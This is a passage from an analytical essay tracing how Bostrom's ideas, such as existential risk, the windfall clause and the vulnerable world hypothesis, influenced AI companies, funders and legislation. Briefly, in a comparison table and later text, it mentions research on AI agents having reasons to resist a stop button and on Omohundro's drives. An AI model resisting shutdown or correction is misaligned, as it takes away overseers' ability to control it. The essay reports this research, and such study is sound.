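Sandberg calls the proposal influential but names no company that adopted it, and none of the leading AI companies had publicly done so by the end of 2025. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with the rest to go to its non-profit. This was a year before the detailed proposal but five years after Bostrom's book, which the founders knew. OpenAI abandoned the limit when it restructured in October 2025, and its non-profit received about a quarter of the company's shares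 instead. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but these personal pledges don't bind the company.

The clause had people to bring it to an AI company, since O'Keefe and his co-author Jade Leung both went to work at OpenAI. The main obstacle was its cost to investors, who were putting up billions for a chance at the enormous profits it covered. A company could also avoid the obligation by spending its income on computers to keep its profits below the threshold, and one with profits above 1 percent of world output might be too powerful for any court to hold to its promise.

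### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagined that anyone could have made a nuclear weapon by passing an electric current through metal between sheets of glass. Before the physics was done, nobody knew that making one would be much harder than that.

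Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless three conditions change. States can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, the world can't reliably stop states from harming one another, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use almost any weapon. He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population.

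If one person in 100 million wanted to destroy a city and could do it at home, a world of eight billion would contain 80 such people. If the police had an independent 99 percent chance of stopping each of them, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or 55 percent. To reduce that to 5 percent, the police would need a more than 99.9 percent chance of stopping each person. The arithmetic is the same as in the unilateralist's curse.

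Bostrom therefore considered what near-perfect policing would require. In his "high-tech panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI programs check the recordings for suspicious behaviour and alert human officers, who can intervene within minutes. He did not recommend building this now, and he acknowledged that a tyrant could misuse it. But he thought the possibility of a black ball was a reason to develop the ability to introduce such measures quickly.

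Scholars debated the paper widely, Sandberg writes, but the panopticon got much of the attention. In a 2021 essay against longtermism, Torres used it as an example of what people might justify in the name of humanity's potential. Buterin's decentralised defence is an attempt to survive dangerous technology without giving anyone the power to monitor everyone. Governments have adopted narrower measures, such as controls on nuclear material, but those began long before 2019 and limit access to particular technologies without mass surveillance.

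The surveillance proposal would do a government great political damage, which is enough to explain why none has taken it up. The hypothesis behind it is also hard to test. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, and the anthropic shadow can't account for that, because a disaster that killed 15 percent of people would leave billions of survivors to remember it. Supporters can answer that the past is a poor guide to future risk, because biotechnology and AI may soon put far more destructive power in private hands.

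Another objection to the panopticon follows from Bostrom's own ranking of disasters. Humanity could recover from the death of 15 percent of its members, but perhaps not from a world government that can watch everybody all the time. The panopticon could therefore cause an existential disaster while preventing one that humanity would survive. By his ranking, it makes sense only if the black ball threatens far more than 15 percent of people, or if someone can design the system so that its subjects could dismantle it.

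## What the cases share and where they differ

Altman and Musk acted on one of Bostrom's ideas within about a year. Three of his other ideas have no known use outside his circle. In the table, "use" means that someone applied the idea in a decision, a research design or an official text.

| Idea | First statement | First documented use | Years between | Carriers | Kept | Dropped | Strongest rival explanation |
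|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future lives as a reason for giving | 2003 | Open Philanthropy's AI grants, 2015 | 12 | Shulman, Vassar, Karnofsky | Priority for preventing catastrophe | The count of future lives | Progress in deep learning |
| Existential risk as one category | 2002 | British government volume, 2014; American law, 2022 | 12; 20 | Beckstead, Ord, Global Challenges Foundation | Assessing unlike threats together | Lost potential (in the American law) | COVID-19 |
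| Misaligned AI, in research | 2008 | "Safely Interruptible Agents", 2016 | 8 | Armstrong, Orseau | Reasons to resist a stop button | The superintelligent machine | Engineers would have met the problem anyway |
| Misaligned AI, in law | 2008 | Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 15 | GovAI, Center for AI Safety | Loss of control | Extinction | ChatGPT |
| A lasting advantage for the first superintelligence | 2014 | OpenAI, 2015 | 1 | Musk, Altman | Fear of a single winner | Advice against racing | Competition between companies |
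| Information hazards | 2011 | Biotechnology papers, 2018 | 7 | Lewis, Millett, Esvelt | Limits on access to risky findings | The milder hazards | Asilomar, the Fink report and computer security |
| Differential technological development | 2002 | Buterin's d/acc, 2023 | 21 | Sandbrink, Buterin | Protective technology first | Central surveillance | Safety engineering |
| Moral status of digital minds | 2011 | Anthropic's welfare work, 2024 | 13 | Long, Fish | Storing retired models | Saving each running copy | Users' fondness for chatbots |
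| Brain emulation | 2008 | A progress report, 2025 at the latest | 17 at most | A small research field | The definition of emulation | Eon's fly skipped the learning test | Neuroscientists wanted wiring maps |
| Anthropic shadow | 2010 | None known | – | Researchers at the institute | – | – | – |
| Windfall clause | 2014 | None known; OpenAI's 2019 limit on returns came closest | – | O'Keefe, Leung | – | – | – |
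| Vulnerable world | 2019 | None known | – | – | – | – | – |

The intervals depend on the starting point. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* traces the fear of machines that dominate people to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Counting from that essay would add 48 years to the intervals in both rows on misaligned AI.

Most people who adopted an idea dropped its most ambitious part. Funders, members of Congress and engineers all had to persuade colleagues who did not accept the theory. Altman and Musk, who had to persuade very few people, kept the most dramatic part of the theory but ignored the advice that came with it.

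Most of the ideas that people used were brought to them by someone who had worked at Bostrom's institute or alongside its staff. But having someone to bring an idea in wasn't enough, since two people brought the windfall clause to OpenAI and it still wasn't used.

### Three accounts of how research reaches policy

The sociologist Carol Weiss argued in the 1970s that officials seldom apply a study's findings directly to a decision. More often, concepts from research slowly change what officials regard as a problem, and they may not know where the concepts came from. She called this "enlightenment" and warned that oversimplified ideas can spread in the same way.

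Her account fits the spread of existential risk as a category. The Senate committee cited no philosopher but wanted a single assessment covering supervolcanoes, pandemics and AI. Her account also fits Karnofsky, who knew Bostrom's argument for about eight years before he acted on anything like it. Her warning fits the Super Intelligence Force. But the account is very hard to disprove, because it predicts that officials won't cite their sources, so a missing citation can't count against it. A historian who relies on it could find influence anywhere.

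The political scientist John Kingdon gave politics and timing a bigger role in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). In his account, problems, proposals and political moods develop separately. Advocates keep a proposal ready until the three come together in a "policy window", which may soon close.

The American law of 2022 fits this well. The pandemic had made disasters a respectable subject, and the sponsors could attach their text to the annual defence bill. The British MPs who recommended an AI commission in 2016 had a proposal but no window. AI regulation fits less neatly. ChatGPT opened a window, but "Frontier AI Regulation" and SB 1047 both came afterwards, so not all the proposals existed beforehand. There was, however, already a group of people who agreed on what was wrong and could write proposals quickly.

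The windfall clause is harder to explain with Kingdon's theory. The clause had already been drafted when OpenAI restructured in 2025, but the company removed its limit on returns instead of adopting the clause. People can use an opening to weaken a rule as well as strengthen it, and those with the most at stake may be better prepared for the opening than the idea's supporters.

In 1992 Peter Haas, another political scientist, described "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim. Governments turn to these networks when unsure what to do. Haas had studied how they helped governments agree to clean up the Mediterranean and protect the ozone layer.

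This is the best account of how the wording spread. People from the field helped to write the UN's definition of existential risk and the European code on AI, and Millett runs the body that controls access to Microsoft's protein data. But one of Haas's conditions is missing. Atmospheric chemists could settle many of their disputes about ozone with measurements, whereas AI researchers disagree about what would count as evidence of a risk of extinction. Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement in 2023. Matsakis (2023) noted in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, called the idea that AI might kill humanity "preposterous" that October.

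None of these accounts fits OpenAI's founding very well, because they are mainly about governments, and Altman could email Musk without a policy window or a panel of experts. The accounts also describe routes by which ideas influence policy, and a law can follow all three at once. They cannot establish whether Congress would have passed the law without that influence.

### Nuclear winter

The idea of nuclear winter began as a calculation, so it is useful to compare it with ideas that began as definitions. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a study in *Science* of how much sunlight the smoke and dust from a nuclear war would block. In their main case, a 5,000-megaton war, temperatures far inland in the Northern Hemisphere fell well below freezing for months. Even 100 megatons could have a similar effect if used on cities, which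 contain so much to burn. The main calculation used a single column of air, with no winds to spread the smoke and no ocean to supply warmth.

In his *Foreign Affairs* article that winter, Sagan suggested a rough threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, above which a war might bring on the climatic disaster. A country that attacked with more than that could ruin its own harvests even if the enemy never fired back. He therefore wanted both superpowers to cut their arsenals, which were then many times larger, to below the threshold.

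Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev both later referred to the science. In a February 1985 interview with the *New York Times*, Reagan said that "a great many reputable scientists" thought a nuclear war could have no winner, and compared its effects to those of a volcanic eruption that had brought snow in July. Gorbachev said in 2000 that knowing about nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act.

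Reagan's remark shows that he had heard of the theory, but not that it changed his policy. A month later, the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter strengthened the case for what the administration was already doing, including missile defence. Gorbachev's testimony is better evidence because he describes a motive, but he was speaking long afterwards about a decision that made him look good. A failing economy and the Chernobyl accident also gave him reasons to disarm. Meeting records showing that he changed a negotiating position after a briefing on nuclear winter would be much stronger evidence.

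The science soon became less clear. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, nicknamed "nuclear autumn". In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells might damage harvests in South Asia, but the smoke did not rise high enough. Interest faded until about 2007, when newer models again showed severe cooling that lasted for years. Open Philanthropy funded some of the later modelling.

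Governments then asked for new assessments. Congress ordered one from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in 2025. The committee traced the effects from explosions to fires, smoke, climate and food, and found large gaps in what is known about them. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to set up a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, the UN's first such study since the late 1980s. Britain, France and Russia opposed it. The panel is due to report in 2027.

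Nuclear winter had a published model, a famous advocate and a frightened public, but historians can still argue about whether it influenced anyone who commanded missiles. Its temperature forecasts were also a weakness, because they could be publicly proved wrong and damage the reputations of the scientists who made them. Better computer models can't refute Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which may have helped it survive but also gives officials less to check.

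### Whose values came with the ideas

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that most influential work on existential risk belongs to a "techno-utopian approach" built on three beliefs: total utilitarianism, transhumanism and a strong form of longtermism. Under total utilitarianism, the best world is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. Under this form of longtermism, effects on the far future can decide what people should do now.

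Few people hold these beliefs. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent of the 760 respondents were men. But these beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. Under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, and so would extinction in a nuclear war next year.

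Toby Ord's definition doesn't specify what humanity's "potential" is. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then take a long time to decide. Cremer and Kemp reply that humanity can't identify threats to its potential until it knows what that potential is. They think Bostrom's openly transhumanist wording at least lets readers see what they are being asked to accept.

In "Democratising Risk", Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worry that attempts to reduce existential risk could do harm. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers that they then kept, and the American response to nuclear weapons gave the President sole authority to launch them. Fear of extinction could be used to justify almost anything, including the panopticon of constant surveillance that Nick Bostrom described. Cremer and Kemp propose separating the science of extinction risk from the ethics of humanity's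 future, and putting policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

This criticism applies to some cases much more than others. The American definition, which covers only extinction, is already close to the separation that Cremer and Kemp recommend. Donors and company founders, by contrast, had no legislature to filter out their values. For example, nobody else had a vote when Altman and Musk decided that the world would be safer with another company building superintelligence.

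One reply is that an unpopular moral view may be correct, which Cremer and Kemp themselves accept. Another is that fear of extinction is much more common than support for the philosophy behind it. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. A third is that democracy also leaves people out, since the unborn people Beckstead and Ord want to benefit can't sit in a citizens' assembly.

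Cremer and Kemp's case for assemblies also relies partly on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who argued that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of the best individual solvers. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that their theorem is nearly trivial and can't support such a general claim. Her objection doesn't affect the simpler argument that people should have a say in risks they will bear.

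### Closed networks and funded fellows

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes four ways the AI safety community develops and spreads its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. A newcomer can get advice on which job to take, read the papers that the forum recommends, and enter a contest on a question that a donor chose without meeting anyone who thinks the question is a bad one.

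*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises Ahmed and colleagues' concern about a possible "monoculture" in a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation and has outsized influence on policy. It recommends that researchers publish their materials and disclose the results of attempts to break their own systems, so that outsiders can challenge the work.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers to show that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics, which studies harms such as biased software, mostly stay within their own field, with only fragile links between the two. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* sees some benefit in this, because a separate community could avoid academia's problems, though it might also lose some of academia's strengths. Early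 criticism may be one of those strengths. Omohundro described his drives in 2008, but Gallow did not publish his much weaker results on randomly chosen desires until 2024, when negotiators had already put loss of control into European law.

Money makes criticism harder. When Cremer and Kemp first released their paper in 2021, they wrote that senior scholars had privately warned them it could cost them funding. But Cremer had worked at Bostrom's institute and Kemp at the Cambridge centre, and Thorstad wrote some of his objections at another Oxford institute with close ties to the movement. The field employed several of its best critics, which many fields don't do, though we don't know how many others kept quiet.

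In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), the three senators closest to the majority leader on AI each had a fellow, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI developers. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics called this a conflict of interest because the funder had ties to the leading AI companies, which might benefit more from licences than their smaller rivals would. They also feared that talk of long-term risks would displace rules with more immediate effects.

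The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed the fellows, says it supplies expertise that officials lack, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* The practice was legal and had precedents. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay such salaries, and TechCongress has placed 140 technologists in Congress over about a decade, using a model borrowed from a health charity, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). The sums were also small by Washington's standards. Open Philanthropy (2022) gave about $2.9 million for that year's fellows, while five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying.

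Comparing budgets somewhat understates the influence fellows could have, because a fellow may help write the memo a senator reads before a meeting that a lobbyist had to request. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that fellows sometimes worked on policies that effective altruists care about, and describes the movement's interest in limiting chip exports to China. Security officials had many reasons of their own to want those limits, so showing influence would require finding a provision that a fellow added or changed. The most obvious candidate, Blumenthal's licensing plan, has not become law.

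In 2023, critics suspected the network of helping AI companies avoid stricter rules. By September 2026, Forlini reports, Trump's officials were attacking effective altruism for the opposite reason, as an obstacle to American dominance in AI, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused it of trying to "strong arm" the military. Haas assumes that officials want the experts' advice, but they can quickly stop wanting it from a network that depends on a few donors and one movement's reputation, even if the advice is good.

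### The charge of distraction

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already doing harm. A House of Lords committee later warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds a complaint from poorer countries that wealthy people's fears about the future can draw attention away from present suffering.

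In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each person saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was, and how much it would matter.

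The table compares people who read about existential risks with people who saw no headlines. The earlier study is the first study for the two questions about what AI can cause and the second study for the other questions.

| Question | Scale | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause existential harms? | 1–5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| Can AI cause immediate harms? | 1–5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
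| How likely are immediate harms? | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How great would their impact be? | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*Statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Only one figure in the last three rows is negative, though all of them should be if existential risk were a distraction. That figure narrowly missed significance after the correction (*p* = 0.051), and the larger third study did not replicate it. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

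*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a forum post, concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That is a stronger conclusion than the experiments support. Participants could rate every danger highly without having to choose between them, whereas a parliament that spends a month on one bill can't spend it on another. Hoes herself was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

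The experiments also can't show how years of headlines affect a newspaper's staffing or a foundation's budget. Sunak's summit probably took officials' time from other work. But California offers some evidence against a simple trade-off. Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills, including several on deepfakes, in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047.

*Big bang, low bar*, an essay by Huw Price, answers the *Nature* editorial by arguing that even a modest probability deserves serious attention when the possible harm is enormous. On this view, critics need to show that the risk is very small, not just that it is hypothetical. This is a fair demand, but Price helped found an institute for studying such risks, and his argument doesn't settle how much attention is enough.

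Advocates may have practical reasons to talk about present harms too. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They also found that concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. Schell's warnings about extinction did help mobilise Americans in 1982, but his readers had seen what an atomic bomb does to a city.

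## How to judge conceptual research before its uses are clear

Hoes and Gilardi could test whether warnings about existential risk from AI distract people from its immediate harms by showing headlines to some people and not to others. Nobody can test a philosophy paper's influence this way, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the paper. Donors and universities still have to choose which conceptual research to pay for, usually long before anyone can use it, and they mostly rely on what earlier research is supposed to have achieved.

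### Case studies and their witnesses

British universities describe such achievements in impact case studies for the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment that helps decide their funding. Each case study is about five pages long and covers effects outside academia, on anything from health to public policy. These effects counted for 20 percent of a university's result in 2014 and 25 percent in 2021. In *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 Impact Case Studies*, Stevenson, Grant and colleagues (2023) examined more than 6,000 case studies from the 2021 round. Three case studies, one from 2014 and two from 2021, deal with existential risk.

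| Case study | Main claims | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2014 | Advisory roles, lectures and audiences | Web pages, press coverage and a statement from a BBC correspondent |
| Oxford, 2021 | Changed policies, company standards and grants | Parliamentary reports, blog posts and a funder's email |
| Cambridge, 2021 | A parliamentary group, a draft bill and new publishing habits | Statements from people involved |

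In 2014 the University of Oxford listed organisations that Bostrom had advised, including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and the MacArthur Foundation. It also reported that 1.2 million people had read a BBC article about his work in one day. This shows that organisations wanted his advice and that many people read about his work, but not what BAE Systems did with the advice. The clearest example of a changed decision in the university's account is that the insurer Amlin paid for joint research after he advised it.

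By 2021 the universities of Oxford and Cambridge were both claiming much more influence. Oxford still cited sales of *Superintelligence*, which had passed 250,000 copies, but it also linked particular recommendations by MPs and peers to its researchers. Cambridge cited witnesses who said that the parliamentary group and the Future Generations Bill would not exist without its centre.

Some things can only be learned from testimony. Lord Bird, for example, knows better than any historian whether he would have started his campaign alone. But he has to imagine what would have happened otherwise, and people who have received help tend to give generous credit for it. The assessment rules also encourage a particular answer. A university has to show that the effect would not have happened, or would have been much smaller, without its research, and the Cambridge witnesses say almost exactly that.

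The university also chooses its witnesses. Suppose ten people saw how a decision was made. If the research mattered, each has an 80 percent chance of giving it credit. If it didn't, each still has a 20 percent chance of doing so, out of politeness or poor memory. Credit from a witness picked at random is good evidence, since it is four times as likely if the research mattered. But a university that needs only one favourable letter has an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding one even if the research made no difference, assuming the witnesses judge independently. Such a letter is very weak evidence that the research mattered, even if its writer is sincere.

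Assessors can ask a chosen witness for documents, such as drafts from before and after the advice, and check the dates. According to Cambridge's case study, the economist Partha Dasgupta, who chaired its centre, co-organised a workshop at the Vatican in May 2014 and afterwards encouraged Pope Francis to speak about climate change. The case study says the resulting report partly informed the Pope's 2015 encyclical on the environment. The report may have informed the text, but the Vatican had announced in January 2014, four months before the workshop, that Francis was already working on the encyclical.

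Another weakness of the case studies is their deadline. Stevenson and colleagues found an average of about ten years between the start of the research and the end of the impact, but this average can't include effects that haven't happened yet. The idea of existential risk took more than ten years to get from Bostrom's 2002 paper into a British government volume, and about twenty to reach an American law. Oxford's 2021 case study dates its research from 2013, but in testimony included in the study, Open Philanthropy credits "Astronomical Waste", which Bostrom published in 2003.

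### Why Hindsight and TRACES disagreed

In the 1960s two American studies gave nearly opposite answers about research done without a use in mind, largely because they covered different periods. The first, Project Hindsight, was for the Department of Defense, which had spent about ten billion dollars on science and technology between 1945 and 1963 and wanted to know what it had got for its money. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes how teams of specialists compared 20 weapons and other military systems with their predecessors to find what technology was new. The teams traced that technology back to 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it.

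In 1967, Chalmers Sherwin, who oversaw the project, and a colleague reported that a recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95 percent of the events. Only 0.3 percent, about two events, came from undirected science, which aims to expand knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem.

The National Science Foundation, which funds undirected science, commissioned its own study from researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES), published in 1968, examined the history of five civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope.

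| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Subject | 20 military systems | 5 civilian innovations |
| Earliest work counted | 1945 | The 1850s |
| Share from undirected research | 0.3% | About 70% |

The figures in TRACES show how much a history's starting date matters. Twenty years before an innovation appeared, 70 percent of the undirected events behind it had already happened, compared with 38 percent of the events that had a practical mission. If 70 of 100 events are undirected and, for simplicity, the other 30 all have a mission, a historian who looks back only 20 years will miss 49 of the undirected events and about 11 of the others. She will count 21 undirected events and about 19 with a mission, and conclude that undirected research supplied about half of the total rather than 70 percent.

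Half is still far more than 0.3 percent, but Hindsight also shortened the period by counting only what a new weapon had and the old one lacked. This excluded Newton's laws and everything else that engineers already knew when they built the older weapon. The remaining events mostly date from the years between two generations of the same weapon, which was seldom enough time for undirected research to get from a laboratory into a weapon. The Hindsight teams found that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 or more.

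Dates explain only part of the difference between the two studies. TRACES chose new kinds of inventions, which would be expected to draw on more basic science than an improved torpedo, and had a lot of freedom in deciding what counted as undirected research. Each study's findings also suited its sponsor. Both studies counted events without weighting them by importance, so a small improvement to a mine counted as much as the transistor.

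Sherwin and his colleague accepted that undirected science might be valuable over 50 years or more. They thought it usually reached engineers as a finished theory or through handbooks, textbooks and university courses. Conceptual work can spread in the same way, so a count of citations can miss its influence. Congress, for example, defined existential risk without citing a philosopher, much as an engineer uses Maxwell's equations without citing Maxwell.

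### Years gained and harm risked

Judging research over a longer period makes it easier to find uses for it, but also easier to give it too much credit, because other people have more time to reach the same idea. Suppose a paper starts a field worth 10 units of good a year for 40 years, or 400 units in total. If somebody else would have written much the same paper three years later, the field would have existed for 37 of those years anyway, so the paper added 30 units.

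The paper may also have done harm, for instance by giving a dangerous idea to a careless company. If it had a 20 percent chance of causing 200 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.2 × 200, or 40 units. With an expected benefit of 30 units, the paper has an expected net loss of 10 units, even though the field it started is a great success.

A small chance that nobody else would ever have had the idea can reverse this result, because the paper would deserve credit for all 400 units in that case. If that chance is 5 percent, the paper's expected gain is 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 400, or 48.5 units.

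| What the evaluator counts | Gain | Harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The field's whole value | 400 | – | +400 |
| Three years' head start | 30 | – | +30 |
| The head start and a 20% chance of harm | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| The same, with a 5% chance that the idea would otherwise never have come | 48.5 | 40 | +8.5 |

A chance of just under 3 percent would be enough to break even. No historian can tell whether the chance for a real paper is 1 percent or 5 percent, so even a careful evaluator may be unable to say whether the paper did more good than harm.

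A paper's harms, like its benefits, have to be measured against what would have happened without it. If another paper would have given a company the same idea three years later, the first paper is responsible only for the effects of the company getting the idea earlier. People who blame Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for OpenAI, for example, have to exclude the harm from any AI race that would have taken place without the book.

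### Paying for work with no known use

Abraham Flexner, the founding director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, thought funders should worry less about use. In "The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge" (1939), he argued that James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz deserved most of the credit for radio because they had studied electromagnetic waves with no practical aim, and their work made Guglielmo Marconi's invention inevitable. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering said much the same about Maxwell and Hertz in its report, even though it traced only 0.3 percent of the advances it studied to undirected research. Flexner admitted that giving scholars their freedom would waste some money and free a few "harmless cranks".

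Flexner's argument is open to survivorship bias, because people rarely write about research that never proved useful. It also fits existential risk research badly. Sandberg recalls Bostrom writing in 2006 that his institute chose questions where new insights would do most to help humanity navigate its future, which is close to the opposite of working without a practical aim. Flexner could call his cranks harmless because he was thinking of people who might achieve nothing, but a mistaken theory about how to handle dangerous technology can do damage if anyone acts on it.

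Bostrom had a different defence. In a 2014 talk in Oxford he discussed "crucial considerations", ideas that would greatly change which actions look best if people accepted them. An example is the shift in "Astronomical Waste" from favouring faster technological development to putting safety first.

Searching for such ideas can be worthwhile even if the search usually fails. For example, a donor is about to fund a programme that she expects to do 100 units of good, but there is a 10 percent chance that she has overlooked something and it will do 100 units of harm. If she goes ahead, the expected result is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100, or 80 units of good. If she could first find out for certain through research whether the programme is harmful, she would cancel it if it was, and the expected result would rise to 90. The research is therefore worth 10 units of good, even though it has a 90 percent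 chance of only confirming her plan.

When research confirms an existing plan, that result alone doesn't show whether the researchers searched well for crucial considerations. A donor who changes her decision because of one such consideration also can't know whether another will reverse it again. Bostrom advised learning more before doing anything drastic, and looking for aims that seem good on most views of the future. He thought that more peace and international cooperation probably qualified, but was unsure about faster economic growth.

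Holden Karnofsky proposed a way to fund such uncertain work in a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving". Like an investor in start-ups, Open Philanthropy would accept many failures in the hope that a few enormous successes would more than make up for them. It would consider a project that was more than 90 percent likely to fail if success would be valuable enough. Karnofsky didn't want to require strong evidence or expert agreement, since other funders might have rejected the best opportunities for lack of both.

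One of his examples was Katharine McCormick, an heiress who paid for much of the work on the contraceptive pill. TRACES also covers the pill, and follows it back to decades of undirected science. The pill needed both the undirected science and McCormick's funding for a definite product, but a historian will recommend whichever kind of support their account starts with.

A hits-based funder can also be wrong for a long time without finding out. Suppose she makes 30 grants of equal size and believes each has a 10 percent chance of returning 50 times its cost. If she is right, she can expect five times her money back and has a 96 percent chance of at least one hit. If the true chance is only 2 percent, she can expect only to get her money back, but she still has a 45 percent chance of at least one hit, which would look like proof that she was right. A run of failures is almost as hard to learn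 from, because she expected most grants to fail.

Someone judging conceptual research can learn faster by writing down in advance what a project should have produced after two or three years if it is going well. If a theory is going to influence computer scientists, at least one of them should be working on it by then, even though its main success may take 20 years.

### The objection from cluelessness

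Some philosophers doubt that anyone can estimate distant effects. James Lenman's "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) gives the example of a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, one of whose distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have foreseen this however carefully he thought. Lenman concluded that people can't choose acts by their total consequences, because nearly all the effects of any act are in a future we can't foresee. If he is right, this is a serious problem for research intended solely to benefit the distant future.

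Hilary Greaves answered part of the objection in "Cluelessness" (2016). Helping someone across a road may hold up traffic and change which children are born later, but we have no more reason to think a future tyrant will be born if we help than if we walk on. These unknown effects cancel out in our estimates, so we can act on the effects we know about. She thought a harder kind of cluelessness remains when we have good reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them.

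Early writing about superintelligence is a case of this harder kind. It gave AI companies a reason to be careful, but it also gave Altman and Musk a reason to start another one. In the invented example of the paper with a head start of three years, an evaluator might only be able to put the chance of harm between 5 and 40 percent. The expected value would then be anywhere from a gain of 20 to a loss of 50. The evaluator could take the midpoint, but that number would reflect a choice about how to treat ignorance rather than any knowledge of the effects.

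Cluelessness doesn't favour doing nothing, though, because refusing a grant has distant effects too. It does cast doubt on the claim that work for the distant future is far better than, say, preventing malaria. Even that comparison isn't simple, because saving lives today also has large and disputed effects on later populations, as Greaves pointed out.

Some distant effects are fairly easy to foresee. According to a University of Oxford summary, Bostrom argued in a 2009 paper that the long-term future can in some ways be easier to predict than the near future. For example, nobody knows what people will want in the year 3000, but if humanity goes extinct before then, there will be no people. This helps to establish the value of preventing extinction, but a funder also needs to know whether a particular paper or institute makes extinction less likely, which this reasoning doesn't help to show.

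When a funder doesn't know whether a project will help or harm, I think the most useful response is to start small, prefer reversible steps, and pay someone to look for early signs of damage. This approach suits conceptual research fairly well, because employing a few philosophers costs little and their first drafts seldom have large effects. It suits a large AI company much less well, because investors and employees will resist any attempt to close it.

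### What the institute learned

Funders who can't predict a paper's uses can still judge the conditions in which people write it. Sandberg ended his history of the Future of Humanity Institute with advice for anyone who wants to start another one. He was an insider and was sorry to see it close, but he is fairly frank about its mistakes.

Sandberg's main lesson about money is that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is more valuable than a large amount. He quotes an online comment from the early years, written on the institute's behalf, whose writer worried that private donors might hold it against the institute that it had done less relevant work to win academic grants. An evaluator who reads only a list of publications can easily blame researchers for work their previous funders wanted.

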